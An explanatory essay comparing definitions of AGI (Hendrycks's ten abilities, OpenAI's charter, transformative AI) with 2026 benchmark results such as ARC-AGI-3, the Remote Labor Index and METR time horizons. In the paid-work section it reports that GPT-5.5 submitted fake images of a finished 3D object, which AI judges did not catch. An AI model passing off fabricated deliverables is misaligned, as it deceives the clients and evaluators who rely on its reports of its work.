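| System A | 90% | 0 out of 10 | Passes | Fails |
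| System B | 80% | 8 out of 10 | Passes | Passes |

System A has the higher total but can't retain what it learns, so an employer would have to brief it again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, comparing the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores instead of the total alone. Their own definition avoids the problem because a system can't average 100% without getting full marks on every ability. The problem returns when someone uses a lower pass mark or treats the total as a measure of how close a system is to AGI. Adding up the scores also fits poorly with their comparison of a mind to an engine, which they describe as constrained by its weakest parts.

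The equal weighting of the ten abilities is also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57%, though its score on its weakest ability would still be zero.

They also publish no score for a typical well-educated adult, and full marks require mastering everything on the list, including calculus, so many graduates would fall short. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their team at Google DeepMind, which again included Legg, proposes giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting where a system falls among them on each of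 ten faculties. These faculties overlap with Hendrycks's abilities but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition. Burnell and colleagues want the results reported as a profile rather than a single total, and one profile they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties.

This standard is considerably higher than the level of an average person, because it requires a machine to match the median on all ten faculties, which most people can't do. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than half unless the same people are above the median on every faculty.

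Some critics think the whole approach is modelled too closely on people. *a bad definition of agi*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, focuses on the score of zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues did not allow external tools in those tests because they regard looking things up as a "capability contortion", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. The essayist asks why a model may then write out its reasoning step by step, since that also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The essayist also argues that a future AGI might consist of several parts that are stupid on their own but clever together, and that it would fail if the testers switched some of them off.

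Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons in the original paper: feeding a model ever longer notes takes a lot of computation, overloads its attention, and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. The last reason is the most convincing because testers could check it by asking a system to use what it learned in a month-long project, with whatever tools it normally has. The low score would be fair if the system failed, but a zero would be hard to justify if it succeeded.

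Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its harness, which is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. They admit this is odd, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Todd expects a newer model in a good harness would score much better on memory, but he doubts it would reach 100% on everything. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists no score for any model after GPT-5.

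Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, objects that "general intelligence" already has a meaning in psychology, where it refers to a common factor behind performance on different mental tests rather than a long list of abilities. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, *g*, in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It typically explains 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores. Krakauer treated AI models as if they were people taking tests. For 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the differences, so in this sense AI models already have general intelligence.

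But the result doesn't show whether AGI has arrived. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which produces a strong common factor whatever the cause, as Krakauer acknowledges. A correlation across a group of models also can't show that any particular model has reached the human level. Still, his point does expose a weakness in borrowing a checklist from psychology. The theory behind the checklist describes how people differ. An ability that nearly all adults share, such as finding their way around their own kitchen, may barely show up in tests designed to tell adults apart, even though a machine could easily lack it.

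### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do rather than by a theory of the mind, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Each part of that phrase adds an imprecise requirement.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 60 carers and cleaners who earn £20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn £60,000 each. An AI system that outperforms all the office workers but can't do physical work would do most of the work if we count wages (two-thirds), but not if we count jobs (40%). Morris and colleagues note that "economically valuable work" might seem to include physical labour, but they doubt that OpenAI means this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

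"Outperform humans" presumably means outperforming the people who do the work for a living. Morris and colleagues match the charter to their Virtuoso level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Todd reads it to mean that, for almost any job, you would rather hire the AI than a person. This test could be easier to pass if the AI is cheap, or harder if clients want somebody they can hold responsible.

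A "highly autonomous" system has to be reliable, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. If a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. It could beat most people on every step and still fail too often to work unsupervised. Most definitions of AGI either leave out this kind of reliability or use a percentile of human performance to measure it.

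It isn't clear whether the charter requires a system to be in actual use. Morris and colleagues object to definitions based on economic value because they think such definitions imply deployment. A law or public distrust might keep a capable system idle, and they don't think either should affect whether it is AGI. These definitions can also miss work that we would normally associate with intelligence but that has little market value, such as making art for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a product such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being intelligent. They are criticizing the $100 billion profit figure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used to define AGI.

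Other researchers have also focused on work but avoided the term "AGI". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. An advantage of Nilsson's test is that it tracks progress as a rising percentage, so nobody has to agree on a start date.

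Surveys of AI researchers have used a much stronger standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines that can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones reports one such survey, in which the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. Their combined forecast for the full automation of labour reached an even chance only in 2116.

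The 69-year gap is remarkable because the two questions are almost the same. The first was about tasks and the second about occupations, but both concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers answered in 2023, so their forecasts are old, but the gap shows that even experts can give very different dates for the same achievement depending on how the question is worded.

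### A change comparable to the Industrial Revolution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on the world rather than its abilities. It is AI that "precipitates a transition" comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that was brilliant at scientific research but hopeless at everything else could therefore be transformative without being AGI. A system could also match people at every mental task but be too expensive or too tightly regulated to change much.

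Karnofsky's definition avoids the arguments about tasks and percentiles, but it depends on what the Industrial Revolution was, which historians dispute. In Crafts and Mills's estimates, growth in British income per head rose from 0.27% to 1.03% a year after 1822, an increase of 0.76 percentage points, or almost a quadrupling. For an economy where income per head now grows by 2% a year, a "comparable" change could therefore mean a rise to about 2.8% or to about 7.6%. Growth might reach 2.8% in a good decade, but no country that was already rich has ever sustained anything like 7.6%.

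If the Industrial Revolution was the movement of men from farming into manufacturing, which Shaw-Taylor dates to about 1550 to 1700, then a slow change in the kinds of work people do might count as comparable even if economic growth hardly changed. The agricultural revolution took thousands of years, so it is even less useful for deciding how fast the change should be.

A definition of transformative AI can also require either that a system cause a transition or only that it be able to cause one. Karnofsky's word "precipitates" requires the transition to happen, so we could identify the first transformative system only in hindsight, as with the start of the Thirty Years War. Todd paraphrases the definition as AI *capable* of causing such change, which would let us apply the term earlier, but only by relying on a forecast. Todd likes the term because it picks out what matters most about AI,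 but he notes that it doesn't identify which systems will be transformative.

### Should people stop saying "AGI"?

Toner thinks it is time to move on from the term "AGI". She compares AGI to a cloud, which you can usefully point at from a distance. When every AI system was narrow, "AGI" referred loosely to something far more capable, and the details didn't matter. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. Serious people claimed that AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She argues that people who use the word can now believe they are discussing the same thing when one means an existing chatbot with tools and another means an AI that could run a civilisation by itself.

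She suggests that people who expect AI to change everything should name the milestone they think will do it, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. For the general idea that AI will get much better, she prefers "superintelligence", because it is still far enough away for a loosely defined term to be useful. Krakauer would replace general intelligence with the "dimension of intelligence", a measure of how many distinct kinds of ability a set of systems has.

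More specific terms would help when people make predictions, because two people who disagree about automated AI research can at least look at the same laboratories. But it can still be unclear whether one of these milestones has been reached. A laboratory could automate 95% of its research and keep a few people to choose the projects. Todd suggests a sensible threshold test for this case, which is whether progress would slow more if the laboratory lost its AI systems or if it fired all its human researchers. Another of Toner's milestones, AI that deserves moral status, is probably harder to define than AGI.

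Todd also wants people to use more precise terms, but he is reluctant to redefine "AGI" to include existing systems. While a machine that can do only some of what people do remains a tool, one that can do almost everything is more like an addition to the workforce, with effects nobody has seen before. If people say we already have AGI and life goes on much as usual, they may stop worrying about the more capable systems to come. This is a reason to choose a demanding definition, but it doesn't show that "AGI" has always had that meaning.

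### The four choices side by side

Aguilera Briones took a typical claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It passed only where AGI simply meant performance on tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks's ten abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency, and the economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration, not a measurement. But it is easy to see how the verdicts could diverge, because the definitions differ on nearly every choice:

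| Definition | Which tasks? | Which humans? | How reliably? | Ability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones | None | Expected reward, with no pass mark | Ability |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | New tasks unlike those in training | People in general, as an implied comparison | Skill gained for a given amount of knowledge and practice, with no pass mark | Ability |
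| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The median adult who has the relevant skill | At least the 50th percentile on an unspecified but very high share of tasks | Ability |
| AGI score, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult who has mastered all ten | Full marks on every ability | Ability, with limits on outside tools |
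| Cognitive profile, from Burnell and colleagues | Tests of ten mental faculties | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school | A percentile for each faculty, with no single pass mark | Ability, including built-in tools |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Presumably the people who do that work | Better than humans, with little supervision | Unclear |
| High-level machine intelligence, in expert surveys | Every task | Human workers | Better and more cheaply, without help | Ability |
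| Karnofsky's transformative AI | Any, if the effect is large enough | None | Well enough to cause the change | Effect on society |

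## How do the AI systems of 2026 measure up?

Few of these definitions come with a test that an AI system can take. In September 2026 the AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, gathered the tests that researchers have proposed and looked for results from GPT-6 Astra. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that no test for AGI is generally accepted. For some of the oldest tests, the society could cite results only from earlier GPT models. One of these is the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine.

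OpenAI's own results for Astra, which the Society lists, vary widely. People who can solve research-level mathematics problems rarely have trouble with a desktop computer, but Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of such problems, and only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary desktop use. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a system works by typing commands.

The Society also warns against adding up what different systems can do. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra wrote the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that software can check. A company could own one model that proves theorems and another that books flights without having a single generally intelligent system.

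### Passing for human

The oldest test on the Society's list is Alan Turing's imitation game. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of typed conversation. People have since treated this forecast as a pass mark.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, have run controlled versions of the Turing test. In their 2024 experiment, each judge chatted with one partner for five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and actual people as human 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a harder arrangement, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was which. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time.

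That result depended on the instructions. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without the persona, judges took it for the human only 36% of the time. They identified it correctly the other 64% of the time, which is below Turing's 70% ceiling but too often for GPT-4.5 to meet the stricter standard of being indistinguishable from a person.

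The test is also rather easy. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, fooled 23% of the judges in the same experiment. Five minutes of small talk is little evidence of whether a system could do a job or learn a new one. Few current definitions mention conversation.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing Chollet's definition, which is about learning efficiently. The player gets a small two-dimensional puzzle game with no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

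The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

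Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. Around June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record of 1.5%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported two very different scores for Astra, depending on the harness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relayed the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

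| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best available | Under 1% | – |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

On the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI could finish the games, because a machine might need to explore much more. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where the objects were and the required order of moves.

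The score doesn't take cost into account. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, or around $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal. Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for general intelligence.

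### Why one model has two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same games. The difference comes from how much of its own thinking it can keep.

Before each move, a model like Astra writes out private reasoning. In July, OpenAI's researchers found that the standard harness threw this reasoning away after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

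The adapted harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the harness has the model summarise it instead of dropping the beginning. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

Most of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra must come from the model rather than the two settings. In OpenAI's July experiment, the same settings raised the older Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a large improvement that still left it below the average person and far below Astra's 99.9%. This result counts against the view of some commentators that the higher score was a kind of trick, as in The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

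A more elaborate harness can raise scores further. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used its own harness to raise the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up that let it write and run code, and Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize doesn't treat those runs as comparable with the human results, because the human testers had no such tools and no notepad.

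A shared interface makes sense for ranking companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games through it. But the adapted harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the adapted harness gives the model no hints about the games.

Saying that "Astra passed ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete without naming the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra passed with its reasoning retained, which is how OpenAI's customers use it, but it has not passed with only its own notes. The harness also affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 beats Astra on the standard one. The date of a pass is less certain too, because somebody can build a better harness for a model that is already out and show that it could have passed months earlier.

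### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours to finish a project. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

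The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.17% and Claude Fable 5 at about 16%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The harness matters here too. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The projects were worth $600 each on average.

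The index has no pass mark. If "most" work means more than half of these projects, 41.3% falls short, though not by much. The best score has more than doubled since July. Even a score above 50% would cover only work that a freelancer can do alone and deliver as a file.

This work is also hard to grade automatically. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

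The research group Epoch AI set a clearer standard by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would an employee's. In February 2026, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two best of November, and none reached the standard for an employee.

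Results on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 sub-industries, suggest why a model can do much of a job and still fall short. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9%. Astra has a score of 73.1% and a pass rate of 42.6%. The score appears to give credit for partly correct work. If so, these systems often get most of a task right but fail it.

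### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt each task, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes an average of the successful times. AI agents then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve that we can write like this:

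p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

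GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR then ran short of long enough tasks and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, uses longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

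METR has never said what task length would count as AGI, and it is hard to see what it should be, since people can work on a project for years. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

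The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

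Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The projections are estimates of what METR would have measured, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution, but METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work. They have clear instructions and an automatic check, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's existing code. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire, who would take longer than an experienced colleague.

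### Ten tasks and ten abilities

At the end of 2024, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, listed ten tasks for AI to manage by the end of 2027. They set the pass mark at eight, which they regard as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and picking up almost any new video game within hours.

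There is good evidence on a couple of these. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. Another task is to translate proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a computer can check. Astra did this for Navier–Stokes, but Marcus and Brundage want a system that can do it for arbitrary proofs.

Three of the ten tasks are beyond nearly everyone: writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. A system must complete eight of the ten to pass, so it has to manage at least one of these. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. This objection is fair if AGI means roughly human ability, because almost every human would fail.

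Hendrycks's checklist of ten mental abilities also has a fixed pass mark, but the latest score on its website is still GPT-5's 57%. The other tests can't show whether newer systems would pass, because none of them measures long-term memory without outside tools, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

### Which weaknesses remain?

Until recently, AI plainly couldn't do long projects. It can now do some that last a few days, judging by METR's working-week horizon and Fable 5.2's results on freelance work. This evidence doesn't show that it can do projects lasting months. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people, so even a horizon of three years would not show that an AI could do three years of someone's job.

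Judgment is the best-documented weakness. METR's November update included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, and it works best when a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones. After examining Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it was unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research.

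Reliability is harder to assess, because a 50% horizon says little about it. Rearranging METR's curve gives the longest task that an agent can do with a chosen chance of success:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent has at least an 80% chance of completing tasks of up to 10 hours, but at least a 99% chance only for tasks of up to 24 minutes. Nobody knows how accurate the curve is at such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

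Learning on the job remains largely untested. ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can learn a small game as they play, at least when the harness preserves their reasoning, but a game is much shorter than a new employee's first week. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a test closer to real employment, in which a judge designs several days of work at a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person. Until someone runs a test like this on current models, it is too early to say whether they can learn a job.

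None of these results cover physical work. The AGI Society's list includes a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Astra can't take this test because it has no body. Other AI systems do act in the physical world, and Waymo has compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers, but a system that can only drive is also narrow, even if it drives well. This gap rules out AGI only for people whose definition includes physical tasks.

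### When each test was passed

The dates below show roughly how long the grey zone in ability has lasted. It began in 2024 if a five-minute conversation counts, and it has not ended. Someone who thinks conversation is too easy a test could date the start to February 2026, when a model first had a 50% chance of completing tasks lasting a full working day, or to September, when Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3. The later dates are harder to defend because they rely on levels of performance that nobody had set as a threshold for AGI.

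| Test | Pass mark | Set in advance as a mark for AGI? | Best result so far | Date passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute chat, one partner at a time | Judges right no more than 70% of the time | No, a forecast by Turing | GPT-4 taken for human 54% of the time | 2024 |
| Five-minute chat, person and machine together | Judges pick the machine at least half the time | No | GPT-4.5 picked 73% of the time | 2025 |
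| METR, tasks of one working day | 50% chance of success | No | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | About 100% | No, ARC Prize ruled this out | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | September 2026 |
| METR, tasks of one working week | 50% chance of success | No | About a week (GPT-6 Astra) | Reported in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | About 100% | No, though ARC Prize expects an AGI to manage it | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Not passed |
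| Remote Labor Index | More than 50%, if "most" work is the standard | No | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Not passed |
| Epoch AI's staff work | The standard for an employee | No | None of six models reached it | Not passed |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | 100% | Yes | 57% (GPT-5, 2025) | Not passed |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | 8 out of 10 by the end of 2027 | Yes, as strong evidence | No verdict yet | Not passed |
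| Coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Makes the coffee | Yes | Astra can't attempt it | Not passed by Astra |

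## Which arguments are given for and against saying that AGI is here?

People had been announcing the arrival of AGI for three years before Brockman did so in September 2026, and the dates they give for it range from 2020 to that month. Most of them rely less on test scores than on arguments about what "AGI" means or how much it is fair to ask of a machine, and so do most of the people who disagree with them.

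### Three years of announcements

The first claim that AGI had arrived came in September 2023, when Altman wrote, perhaps as a joke, that it had "been achieved internally". He took it back within hours. Soon afterwards Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued seriously, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that models such as ChatGPT were already general in the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they knew, and their ability to follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on. This last ability mattered most, because it extends a model's range to anything a user can describe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but compared them to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable American computer of 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose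 electronic computer. They expected the models of 2023 to get similar recognition decades later.

Marcus (2023), writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They had asked Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, whether he accepted the argument. By their account, he replied diplomatically that his Google colleagues were using a lower bar.

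In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen concluded that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, and he asked doubters how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, preferred the phrase "jagged AGI" because such models still failed at some easy tasks.

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) proposes the earliest date for AGI's arrival, 2020, when OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could beat specially trained models at a wide range of language tasks. At about the same time as Sloan's essay, the venture-capital firm Sequoia published *2026*, which defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Its main example is an agent that looks for someone to hire. The agent searches job titles, finds that they reveal little, turns to recordings of conference talks, and has one promising name after 31 minutes. Sequoia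 concedes that agents could then work reliably for only about half an hour.

The most discussed claim that AGI is here appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in fields from philosophy to data science, wrote that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they considered three tiers of evidence instead of a single test. The first is roughly the ability to pass a Turing test, the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the models had reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

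When GPT-6 Astra came out, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried reported. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, his second such claim of the year, according to TechSpot (2026). Shortly before, Altman had said on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

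| Who | When they said it | What had arrived | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 2023 | The language models of that year | They handle tasks nobody trained them for |
| Cowen | April 2025 | o3 | It is as smart as anyone expected AGI to be |
| Sloan | January 2026 | GPT-3, from 2020 | One model did many jobs better than specialists |
| Sequoia | Early 2026 | Coding agents | They recover from mistakes and keep going |
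| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | February 2026 | Current language models | Breadth and depth like an individual person's |
| Huang | Earlier in 2026 | Agents such as OpenClaw | Their popularity |
| Brockman | September 2026 | Astra, or a model close to it | It can use a computer as people do |
| Huang | September 2026 | Astra | None |

### Who still denies it

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting a corporate takeover of a scientific question. According to Todd, Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, which implies that it hadn't arrived yet.

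Some of the people who built up the field under the name AGI also deny that AGI is here. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That is a strange reason to deny that a machine has reached the human level, since very few humans can do what Goertzel can. His other objection, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is stronger. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read much less and would still reason better. His standard is close to Chollet's. It requires efficient learning, so no amount of skill at existing tasks would meet it.

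Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is AGI "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. But without a stable definition we can't say that Astra falls short either, so her argument supports withholding judgment more than denying that Astra is AGI.

### Was generality the whole point?

Supporters of the early dates read the term "artificial general intelligence" literally, which Sloan calls "reading plainly". They argue that language models are general because they do thousands of things, while every famous AI system before them did one. Agüera y Arcas has since offered an explanation of how this generality could have arisen by accident. Predicting the next word in any text takes knowledge of the text's subject, so a model that masters language also learns much else. He therefore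 calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Human abilities are less tied to language, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess intact.

Those who deny that AGI is here reply that the human level was always part of the idea. Both sides appeal to the term's history, which partly supports each of them. In 1997, Gubrud wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain. But Goertzel and his colleagues popularised the term as a contrast with narrow AI, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard and see no evidence that any system has met it. That definition is a poor test of whether AGI has arrived, because it sets no threshold.

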